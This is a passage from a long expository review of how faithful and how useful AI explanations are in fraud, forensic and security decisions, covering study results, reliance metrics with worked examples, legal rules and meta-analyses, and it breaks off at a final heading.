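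When an explanation has a word limit, including a true statement can leave less room for other information. In the law school cases, 38% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanations for non-white applicants included a statement that race and gender had played no part in the decision, compared with 12% of those for white applicants. With a limit of 250 words, explanations that included the statement mentioned 10.7% of the lesser factors in the application, compared with 23.6% for those without it. An agency that requires standard legal wording in every explanation should exclude that wording from the word limit.

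Similar faults occur in a live system that the Singapore bank OCBC uses to find money mules, people whose accounts pass on the proceeds of fraud. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a statistical model scores each customer on 280 features and a language model writes up the ten features with the largest SHAP values. When the bank compared three language models on 20 cases, the most common errors were overstating a feature's contribution to the score, sometimes by a factor of ten, and misreading the ratio of money coming in to money going out. The model the bank chose averaged 4.20 out of 5 for factual accuracy but only 2.90 for completeness.

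All 20 cases were confirmed mules, so the comparison does not show how the texts would read for an innocent customer. Some information is also lost before the language model writes anything. The 15 most important features account for only about 46% of the total attribution across customers, so a list of ten features probably leaves out much of what raised a particular score.

Software can catch many of these errors. He and Martens have a language model read each text and extract the stated order, direction and value of each reason, a method adapted from *How good is my story?* (2024). Ordinary code then compares these with the SHAP table and sends any mismatches back to the model that wrote the text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of texts with errors fell from 30 out of 100 to 3 after two revisions. Most users would probably see a smaller improvement, because He and Martens deliberately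 started with the worst of four sets of texts.

When a model was added to suggest ways to make the text flow better, the order of importance became less accurate on four of the five datasets. The comparison with the record should therefore come after any editing for style, whether by a model or a person. In one test in *How good is my story?*, people's explanations gave the right direction 94.4% of the time and a Mistral model's 99.4%, although people were much better at keeping the reasons in order.

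*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) applies a similar check to descriptions of a language model's internal computations. One type of description scored perfectly on the benchmark prompts, but the score measures only the wording, not the analysis behind it.

### Explanations in another language

*Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a summary that changes what happened. A bank customer writes in Hindi that money has left an account but has not arrived, and the support team reads an English summary saying that the transaction failed. An investigator who read that summary might never look for the missing money.

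Their experiment tested whether the language of an explanation affects its fidelity. Two open models read texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. They gave an answer, copied out the words they presented as evidence, and explained the answer in either the text's language or English. The copied evidence stayed in the original language, so the researchers could test it the same way in both conditions.

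In one task, the Qwen model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. When it explained its answers to Hindi questions in Hindi, hiding the evidence it cited changed 72% of the answers, compared with 46% when it explained them in English. This is a version of comprehensiveness that counts changed answers instead of measuring the fall in a score. Asking for explanations in English made the model cite evidence that mattered less to its answers, but barely changed its accuracy.

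The less faithful evidence often matched human judgement better. For Bengali, its overlap with the words that human annotators chose rose from 0.375 to 0.507, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the explanations were in English. A supervisor who compared the explanations with their own judgement would therefore have preferred the English ones. But with Chinese, Qwen's evidence became less faithful and also overlapped less with the annotators' choices. Banerjee and colleagues found the same for hate speech, where meaning often depends on tone and social context.

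The language instruction was in the prompt from the start, so it could affect both which evidence the model chose and how it wrote the explanation. Asking for the explanation before the evidence made little difference. It might be safer to get the evidence and the explanation in the original language first, then translate them in a separate step, but the study did not test this. Banerjee and colleagues recommend checking explanations in the language of the input and treating the English version as a summary. The models were small and the test questions were machine-translated from English, so the exact figures may not apply to a newer model reading a suspect's messages.

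### Why lay readers prefer prose

People have good reasons to want a written explanation despite these risks. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) showed 166 online shoppers six product reviews, each with two explanations of why it was genuine or fake. One highlighted words in the review, and the other gave a short list of reasons in plain English. On a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (list much better), the average rating was 1.31 for ease of understanding, 1.22 for trust and 1.20 for help with the decision.

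Participants complained that the highlighting seemed arbitrary because nothing explained why a word mattered. The objection is fair when genuine and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary. A few liked highlighting for its speed, and several suggested combining it with shorter prose. That combination seems sensible for investigators, who could use the highlighted words to find the passage behind each reason.

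The study does not show that the prose was more faithful, because it did not measure fidelity. The highlighting came from a specialised classifier, while ChatGPT 5.0 both judged the reviews and wrote the reasons. The researchers based ChatGPT's instructions on interviews with ten people about how they spot fake reviews, and told it to write an explanation that was "convincing" and "trustworthy". They aimed to match how people reason about reviews, not how a model does. They also asked whether the explanations felt helpful, but did not measure whether anyone identified more fake reviews.

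One of the paper's examples shows how prose can make a weak reason seem stronger. A reviewer mentioned buying a toy for a daughter at Christmas and for a son's birthday. The written explanation called this a contradiction that made the story unbelievable, but a parent could easily have bought two. Highlighting the words "daughter" and "son" would have left readers to notice that themselves.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that Martens and colleagues found general users considered a written version of SHAP values more convincing than the values alone in 93% of cases. Readers also understood the model's reasoning much better, but the explanations did not affect whether they agreed with its decision.

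Readers may become more confident simply because they have more to read. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) found that written explanations of energy forecasts increased readers' confidence without improving their accuracy on any of five tasks. A comparison with uninformative text suggested that the content did not cause the increase. The readers were language models standing in for people, so the finding is a reason to test the effect on investigators rather than evidence that they would react the same way.

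### Explaining digital evidence to lawyers and judges

Arizona State University's *Digital crimes leave data trails* describes Legal Laysplainer, a tool that three graduate students built to explain digital evidence in plain language. The tool retrieves passages from US Department of Justice and National Institute of Justice documents and earlier case materials, and a language model bases its explanation on them. The students designed it mainly for forensic experts, but they hope lawyers without an expert could also use it to understand evidence, and police officers could use it to explain a warrant application to a judge.

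The students had a second language model score the explanations for stability, readability and faithfulness to the sources, but the article doesn't report the scores. They hoped to run studies with people but had not yet tested whether the explanations helped lawyers, judges or jurors understand the evidence better. Official documents can support a general explanation of what a file's timestamp is, but a claim about what a timestamp on a particular suspect's laptop proves needs a link to the device record and an expert who can defend it.

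### What the rules ask of an explanation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles for explainable AI in 2021. A system should give reasons for its outputs, its users should be able to understand those reasons, the reasons should correctly reflect how the system produced the output, and the system should operate only within the limits of its design. An explanation that follows these principles must be faithful as well as clear, but the principles are voluntary guidance.

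Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the existing test for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. The party would have to show that the output came from sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the methods suited the facts of the case. A well-written explanation of the output would not be enough. A committee of the US federal courts opened the proposal for comment from August 2025 to February 2026, and a lawyer preparing a case should check what has happened to it since.

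Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on a high-risk AI system. Van den Bulck and colleagues quote its requirement for a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article sets no test of fidelity, though an explanation with an invented reason could hardly be meaningful. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes some police tools for judging the reliability of evidence. Its entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so the right may not cover the company's email filter. Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, so the date may have changed.

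None of these provisions entitles a defendant to a model simple enough to inspect directly, as some legal scholars propose.

### How mock jurors responded to an algorithm

In *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, Rogers and Vanderplas (2023) asked 569 US adults to read testimony from an invented robbery trial. The only evidence against the defendant was a comparison between a bullet from the crime scene and a gun found in his car. Everyone read a firearms examiner's conclusion. For 259 of them, the examiner also reported a score from a bullet-matching algorithm, and a second expert explained how the algorithm worked. The score ran from 0 to 1 and always supported the examiner; it was 0.989 when the bullets matched.

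Adding the algorithm didn't detectably change how credible or reliable people found the evidence. However, 89% of participants had rated the reliability of the examiner's comparison in the top two of seven categories, which left very little room for the algorithm to raise it, so the result doesn't establish that algorithms have no effect on jurors.

Of those who read about both the algorithm's method and the examiner's, 61% rated their understanding of the algorithm's at 4 or 5 out of 5, compared with 81% for the examiner's. Yet 250 of the 259 considered the algorithm's expert moderately or extremely credible, so a juror's trust is poor evidence that the explanation worked.

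Participants did not appear to mistake the match score for the probability that the defendant was guilty. But they read transcripts alone, without deliberating, and the algorithm never contradicted the examiner, so the experiment could not show whether a clear explanation would help a jury reject a wrong result.

Rogers and Vanderplas also describe earlier research by Garrett and colleagues on fingerprint evidence. Some mock jurors were told that the similarity between two prints was 10 times more likely if the prints came from the same person, and others that it was 100,000 times more likely. The two groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought the defendant was to have left the print. A report that correctly gives the email's fraud score as 0.92 may therefore leave a jury too certain, unless it also includes how many emails with that score turn out to be genuine.

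## How is an explanation's usefulness to a decision measured?

Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022) point out in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* that a person may find an explanation of why a claim is misleading both plausible and faithful, and still share the claim. For the fraud email, a direct test of usefulness would compare investigators who see the highlighted words with those who see only the score, and count the fraudulent and genuine payments each group freezes.

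Comparing decisions in this way is expensive, so many researchers measure something easier. They ask people what they think of the explanation, or test whether people can predict the model's output or spot its mistakes. Explanations that do well on these measures often fail to improve decisions.

### Satisfaction and trust ratings

The easiest method is a questionnaire asking whether the explanation was satisfying, helpful or trustworthy. This measures attitudes such as trust rather than reliance, which is a behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on reliance and warns that people can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

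Sun compared how much participants said they relied on an AI system with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so reported reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice. People who used the underlying evidence more tended to report less reliance on the system, while those who used its explanations more tended to report more. An agency that chose software by how much users said they relied on it could therefore choose the product whose users check the evidence least.

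The explanation people rate highest may also not be the one that best helps them predict a model's output. *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI* (Böck, Slijepčević and Zeppelzauer, 2024) compared three kinds of highlight for a model that detects replies opposing hate speech. Participants gave LIME the highest average rating on all five questionnaire qualities, including trustworthiness and helpfulness. But they predicted the model's output slightly better with integrated gradients, the method that left them least confident. The gap was only 2.9 percentage points on five texts, too little to establish which method is better.

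In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 whether an explanation showed why the system reached its output, then checked whether the same participants could predict what the system would do next. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. The ratings may contain a little information about how well people can predict the system, but not enough to base the choice of a product on.

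### Predicting what the model will do

Simulatability is how well a person who has read an explanation can predict the model's behaviour. In a forward test, the person predicts the output for an input. In a counterfactual test, the person sees an input, its output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an altered version of the input. For example, an investigator might see the highlighted fraud email and predict whether the system would still flag it without "Do not call".

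This test is easy to run badly. A LIME chart that includes the predicted probability reveals the model's prediction, so Hase and Bansal used different examples for the explanations and the forward test. They also measured each person's accuracy before showing any explanations, and required a prediction for every input. They made sure the model was wrong on half of the examples, so that people couldn't succeed just by working out the correct answer. Böck and colleagues used only texts that their model had classified correctly, so a participant who understood the text but nothing about the model could have scored perfectly.

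With these controls in place, most explanations made little detectable difference. Hase and Bansal tested five methods on 32 undergraduates with some training in computing or statistics. Only two of 20 overlapping comparisons showed statistically significant gains, and chance alone would produce about one on average. LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points on tables of personal data used to predict income, and a method that displays the most similar stored example raised it by 9.5 points on counterfactual tests. On film reviews, LIME raised accuracy by only 1.0 point. The margins of error were mostly between 8 and 13 points, so the study could easily have missed smaller benefits.

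Language models' self-explanations have produced conflicting results. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Hong and Roth count this as evidence that the explanations help, but in an investigation the harm from so much added confidence would outweigh the benefit of two points of accuracy. One participant abandoned a correct prediction after reading a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, which sounded relevant but did not determine the model's next answer.

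Other researchers use a second language model instead of a human reader. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that self-explanations helped with prediction for every model it evaluated. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that the ordinary explanations of two models did not help. After being trained to explain themselves, those models made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. These claims helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. The two papers used different tasks, which may explain why their results differ.

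Investigators need to judge whether a system's output is correct, and even perfect simulatability wouldn't be enough for that. Someone who learns that the system flags every message with a new account number can predict its flags very well, but still can't tell whether the supplier in a flagged message has really changed banks.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, April 2026) proposed a measure called error verifiability, which is how well a model's written reasons help a reader judge whether its answer is correct. The reader, who may be a person or another language model, judges some answers without the reasons and some with them.

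Zhu and colleagues sort the answers into four groups and give each group equal weight, because simple accuracy would be misleading here. If a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time but catches no errors.

| The model's answer | Verdict without the reasons | What the reasons need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted (false positive, FP) | Expose the error |
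| Wrong | Rejected (true negative, TN) | Leave the doubt in place |
| Right | Rejected (false negative, FN) | Supply what was missing |
| Right | Accepted (true positive, TP) | Raise no false doubts |

$$v_{\text{bal}}=\tfrac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{FP}}+v_{\text{TN}}+v_{\text{FN}}+v_{\text{TP}}\right)$$

Each $v$ on the right is the share of correct verdicts the reader gives in that group after seeing the reasons. A reader who accepts every answer scores 0 on both groups of wrong answers and 1 on both groups of right ones, so $v_{\text{bal}}$ is 0.5, the same as guessing. A reader whose verdicts are all correct scores 1.

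In a check with 19 students and 40 competition maths problems, the students' verdicts on answers were 83.6% accurate without the model's reasons and 80.9% accurate with them. Each student judged eight answers each way, so the difference is four verdicts out of 152. This is not evidence that the reasons helped or harmed accuracy.

Three language models acted as readers for the main experiments, which covered seven models and five sets of questions. They agreed moderately with the students (a kappa of about 0.5). The most accurate models tended to have the lowest verifiability, mainly because readers missed more of their errors. Training one small model, Tulu 3.1, to give replies that people prefer lowered its FP score on school arithmetic from 0.717 to 0.602. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training makes the reasons for wrong answers more fluent, which removes clues that the answers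 are wrong.

Their explanation is plausible, but strong models tend to make mistakes on hard questions, where errors are difficult to find no matter how the reasons are written. Sorting the answers by the reader's first verdict only partly corrects for this. The models tested, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4, are also well behind today's best.

The attempts to improve verifiability are more directly useful to an agency. Rewriting the reasons as numbered steps, in simpler language or in a more professional style did not help consistently, and neither did adding expressions of doubt where the model was less confident. Two methods that added information missing from the original reasons did help. On maths, comparing the answer with several alternatives and pointing out the disagreements raised $v_{\text{bal}}$ by 0.02 to 0.08. On factual questions, having a stronger model check each claim and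 mark the doubtful ones raised it by 0.03 to 0.09. For the fraud email, this would mean adding the account number on file rather than asking for a clearer paragraph.

Judging a model's answer is different from deciding a case. An analyst deciding a case also has logs to consult, a queue to clear and an opinion formed before reading the model's reasons.

### Counting good and bad changes of mind

To find out how advice changes a decision, researchers usually ask for the decision twice. The analyst judges an alert alone, sees the model's output, and then confirms or changes the judgement. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use the cases where the two disagree to define a pair of rates:

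$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{correct switches to the model's advice}}{\text{cases where the person was wrong at first and the model was right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{\text{correct refusals to switch}}{\text{cases where the person was right at first and the model was wrong}}$$

Reliance is appropriate only when both rates are high. Someone who always follows the model scores 1 on the first rate and 0 on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse.

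In a hypothetical set of 100 alerts, each is either a real attack or a false alarm. The analyst alone classifies 70 correctly, and the model classifies 80 correctly.

| Who was right at first | Alerts | Right in the end, without explanations | Right in the end, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Only the model | 24 | 12 | 20 |
| Only the analyst | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Neither | 6 | 0 | 0 |
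| **Total** | **100** | **78** | **80** |

With explanations, relative AI reliance rises from 12/24 (50%) to 20/24 (83%), and relative self-reliance falls from 10/14 (71%) to 4/14 (29%). Accuracy improves by two alerts, which would look like a modest success if it were the only result reported, but the analyst now gives up a correct judgement for a wrong one 10 times instead of 4.

Cruder measures also hide the problem, because they don't depend on whether the model was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of final decisions that match the system's, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the system's answer. In the example, agreement rises from 78% to 92% and switching from 42% to 79%.

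Studies with real participants have found something similar. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only listed features. They also lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation, by somewhere between 1.0% and 24.6%. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the paper concludes that the gain in appropriate reliance isn't evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

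Schemmer and colleagues got a better result when they asked 200 people to classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Highlighting words with LIME raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline statistically significant increase, while relative self-reliance fell only slightly, from 71.9% to 69.5%. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without the highlights and 4.40 with them, so measuring trust alone would not have revealed the change in reliance.

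Both rates leave out alerts on which the analyst and the model initially agreed, because agreement doesn't show whether the analyst relied on the model. In the example, this excludes 62 of the 100 alerts, including the six that both got wrong. An explanation might reveal such a shared mistake, perhaps because it relies on a log entry that the analyst knows is faulty. That would be very valuable, but neither rate would count it.

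### How good could the decisions have been?

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides two reference points for judging the analyst's 80 correct decisions. The baseline is the score from always following either the analyst or the model, whichever is better alone. In the example, that is the model, with 80. The ceiling is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees both judgements and chooses between them as well as the information allows. If that person could always tell which judgement was right, the ceiling would be 56 + 24 + 14 = 94.

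An analyst can fall short of the ceiling by switching too often or too rarely, or by switching on the wrong alerts. To separate these failures, Guo and colleagues calculate the best possible score for the same number of switches. Without explanations, the analyst switched 16 times. If all 16 had been good corrections, the score would have been 56 + 16 + 14 = 86. With explanations, the analyst switched 30 times. At best, these would have included all 24 good corrections and 6 bad ones, for a score of 56 + 24 + 8 = 88.

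$$\text{reliance loss}=\frac{R-R^m}{R-R_\varnothing}\qquad\qquad\text{discrimination loss}=\frac{R^m-B}{R-R_\varnothing}$$

$R$ is the ceiling, $R_\varnothing$ is the baseline, $R^m$ is the best score with that number of switches, and $B$ is the actual score. Dividing by the difference between the ceiling and the baseline, here 14 alerts, makes results from different studies comparable.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
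|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 78 | 80 |
| Best score with as many switches | 86 | 88 |
| Ceiling | 94 | 94 |
| Reliance loss | 8 alerts (0.57) | 6 alerts (0.43) |
| Discrimination loss | 8 alerts (0.57) | 8 alerts (0.57) |

The analyst improved only by switching more often, and became no better at choosing which advice to accept. The number of switches rose from 16, which was too few, to 30, which was too many (24 would have been ideal). Switching on randomly chosen alerts would have given about 74 correct decisions with 16 switches and about 78 with 30, so the analyst's advantage over chance shrank from about four correct decisions to two. Telling the analyst to follow the model every time would also have produced 80 correct decisions, without any explanations.

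If reliance loss is large, an agency may only need to tell analysts how often the model is right. If discrimination loss is large, analysts need information about individual cases, such as the kinds of alert the model tends to get wrong.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, simply following the AI scored almost as well as the best achievable result. People could add almost nothing, so the experiment was a poor test of whether a person and a model can do better together. In another, by Bansal and colleagues, participants answered law school admission questions with AI help. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because people followed the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow it too much, but that this lowered their performance only slightly, and most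 of the loss came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions.

The method's weak point is its ceiling of 94, which is probably too high because no analyst can always know who is right if the logs don't contain the answer. Some of the "discrimination loss" is therefore unavoidable. Guo and colleagues also calculate a lower estimate by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group. A careful report would give both estimates.

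They add that an ideal decision-maker would learn nothing from an explanation, since it only restates information already in the input and the model's recommendation. On this view, explanations help only by making up for people's limited time and attention. A link to a bank record that the model never received, however, adds new evidence.

### Designing a study that could settle it

The strongest evidence comes from the decisions of real users on realistic cases with known outcomes. A study of the alert system would need to assign analysts at random to at least three groups: one working without AI, one with the model's output alone, and one with the output and its explanation. In the invented example, these groups would make 70, 78 and 80 correct decisions. Comparing only the first and last groups would credit the explanation with all ten extra correct decisions, although the output alone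 accounts for eight. A fourth group could see an uninformative explanation, such as random highlights, to check whether any text or colour has the same effect.

Researchers can calculate the reliance rates if they ask analysts to decide before seeing the output, as 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did. Deciding first may also make people more careful than usual. In many security operations centres, analysts see an alert only because a system has already flagged it, so a study should include some analysts who see the output from the start.

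The model should also be wrong about as often as it is in practice. Schemmer and colleagues used a model with 86% accuracy but selected reviews so that it was right on exactly half. This gave them plenty of errors to study, but it made the model much less accurate in the experiment than it would be outside it. People may stay more alert when a system fails half the time than when it fails rarely. If errors are too rare to study at their natural rate, researchers can run a realistic main study and a smaller one with extra errors, and report the results separately.

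Experiments on lay people cannot show how trained staff would respond. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Few tracked how participants' reliance on the AI changed over time, although an analyst's habits after six months of mostly correct flags may matter more than their reactions in the first hour.

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but investigators don't. In the example, explanations produce eight more corrections and six more bad switches. If a bad switch does more than 1.33 times as much harm as a missed correction, the explanations do more harm than good. That could easily happen if most corrections save analysts an hour on a false alarm while the bad switches let real attacks through. In police work, a bad switch might mean accusing an innocent person. Researchers should agree with the agency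 on how to weigh these harms before seeing any results, and report missed attacks and false accusations separately so that readers can apply their own weights.

Detecting a small effect takes many decisions. A study needs about 6,500 alerts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 78% to 80% at the usual 5% significance level. It needs more if a few analysts make most of the decisions, because 50 judgements by one person give less information than one judgement each by 50 people. Most studies are far smaller, so "no significant difference in accuracy" is often weak evidence that an explanation had no effect.

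The damage in the example would be far easier to detect. About 25 alerts of the relevant kind, or fewer than 200 alerts of all kinds, in each group would probably be enough to detect a fall in relative self-reliance from 71% to 29%. A police force or company that can't run thousands of test cases can still find out whether explanations lead its staff to abandon correct judgements.

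## Do AI explanations improve decisions on average?

Explanations improve decisions slightly on average, and the most careful studies leave open whether they help at all. Single experiments are usually too small to detect such a small gain, so researchers combine them in a meta-analysis, which averages many results and gives the more precise ones more weight. Because the experiments score different tasks on different scales, researchers first convert each result to a standardised difference:

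$$g\approx\frac{\bar x_1-\bar x_2}{s}$$

Here $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_2$ are the average scores under the two conditions, and $s$ is the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary from person to person. If investigators' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a $g$ of 0.1 means one extra correct decision per 100.

### The pooled results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. Each experiment measured how well people, the AI, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

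In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) analyzed 33 studies of tasks with right and wrong answers. One analysis compared people who had AI output and explanations with people who had no help (4,589 participants), and the other compared the explanation group with people who had only the AI output (7,706 participants).

| Comparison | Source | Average difference (95% interval) |
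|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no AI | Haag | +0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Explained AI against unexplained AI | Haag | +0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Person with AI against person alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |

These results are compatible because they measure explained AI against different baselines. In the earlier example of 100 alerts, the analyst with explained AI made ten more correct decisions than with no AI, two more than with unexplained AI, and no more than the model alone.

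Vaccaro and colleagues also found that human-AI combinations with explanations did not perform significantly differently from those without. This is consistent with Haag's gain of 0.09. Haag compared groups within the same experiments, while much of Vaccaro and colleagues' comparison was between different experiments, whose tasks and AI systems varied so widely that such a small difference would be hard to detect.

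A gain of 0.09 is very small. A random person given explanations would outscore a random person not given them about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference. An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain this size.

Even this figure may be too high, because studies at higher risk of bias found larger gains. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from problems such as unclear methods of assigning people to groups or excluding participants afterwards. The gain was 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) in studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) in those at low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain was 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15), which could be due to chance. The low-risk studies make a large average benefit unlikely. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, the upper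 end of their interval, 0.14, is a gain of 1.4 points.

The type of explanation made no detectable difference. The gain was 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) for attributions, 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) for similar examples and −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21) for counterfactuals. The last two intervals are wide, so one type could still be moderately better than another.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports the same pattern when the same people answered in three stages. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they saw its explanation. Their confidence rose at the last stage even though their accuracy didn't. The reported statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the one-point fall is weak evidence that the explanations reduced accuracy.

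### Following a better model

A person can beat their own unaided score just by following a model that is better at the task. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from earlier research on spotting fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and people using the AI with explanations 74.6%. Someone who accepted the AI's answer on a random two-thirds of the reviews and judged the rest alone would score about 75% without reading any explanations. In all seven earlier studies for which Bansal and colleagues could compare the scores, the AI alone did better than people using it.

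Vaccaro and colleagues found that the result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the AI was better, the combination performed worse than the AI alone by 0.54 (0.37 to 0.71). When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with results from different tasks that used the same experimental design. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. On bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. This is plausible, but the tasks also differ in other ways, such as how easy it is to spot the AI's mistakes.

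These averages are not enough reason for a fraud unit to remove its investigators. The law may require a person to decide, and an investigator can phone the supplier, while participants in these experiments couldn't do anything equivalent. If a person will decide in any case, the relevant figure is the gain from adding an explanation to the model's output, which was 0.09 or less.

### Why explanations add so little

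One possible reason is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, without examining the explanation itself. Bansal and colleagues tested explanations with 1,626 participants on two kinds of task, judging whether beer and book reviews were positive and answering law school admission questions. People and the AI were about equally good at these tasks. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw highlighted words or written arguments.

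On beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw highlights from LIME scored 88%. On all three tasks, people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, which is called complementary performance. But no type of explanation led to significantly higher scores than showing just the AI's answer and confidence. With about 100 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about two points on beer reviews, so it doesn't rule out a gain as small as 0.09.

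Explaining the AI's answers to beer review and law questions made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This would happen if explanations simply made people more willing to agree with the AI. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* reports a similar problem with model-written explanations: much of the added reliance occurred when the AI was wrong.

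But people don't always ignore an explanation's content. Some of Sun's participants said they treated logical fallacies in an explanation as a warning about the AI's decision. When the AI was wrong about book reviews, highlights improved people's accuracy by 5%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious enough for people to learn to trust it less.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that the main problem is with the explanations, which help with a decision only as far as they let the person verify the answer. For example, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia can confirm where Albert Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review can't confirm that the review is positive, because the reviewer may praise the special effects and condemn the film. The same kind of explanation therefore works for one task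 and fails for another, which would explain why Haag found no clear difference between types of explanation.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. All five results with verifiable answers showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, 21 did not, including one on fraud detection. The remaining three did, but people performed just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already known. The test would be fairer if an independent researcher classified the explanations without seeing the results.

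Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the related idea that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being right. In five studies, 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route as a coloured line, which crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

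In small and medium mazes, the line did not detectably change overreliance (how often people accepted a wrong answer). In large mazes, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. Checking the line takes much less effort than solving a large maze, but only slightly less than solving a small one.

Another group received the route as written directions, such as "left, up, right". These directions neither increased nor reduced overreliance compared with showing only the AI's answer, which helps separate the three explanations for the poor results. Overreliance should have increased if the presence of an explanation were enough to create trust. It should have decreased if people only needed a way to verify the answer, since the directions describe the same route as the line. The result fits the idea that checking has to be easy, because tracing written directions through a maze takes a lot of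 effort.

The comparison with the AI's answer alone was exploratory, and Vasconcelos and colleagues had removed features that might increase trust, such as a name for the AI. The result is therefore weak evidence against the first explanation. The effort of checking also doesn't explain why people in Bansal and colleagues' experiment accepted more wrong answers with explanations than without. Both effects may be real. Explanations may encourage agreement unless they make mistakes easy to see.

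Making the mistake more obvious, by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall, helped further. Nobody accepted a wrong answer in this version, though only 15 people saw it. Raising the reward from 1 cent to 50 cents per correct maze also reduced overreliance. An analyst whose manager counts closed alerts has an incentive to check the AI's answers less carefully.

Highlighting "new account" in the fraud email doesn't expose a mistake in this way, because the words look just as suspicious when the supplier really has changed banks. If the explanation also showed the account number on file, the investigator could easily spot a mistaken flag when the two accounts match, but would still have to phone the supplier when they differ.

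### Deciding before seeing the advice

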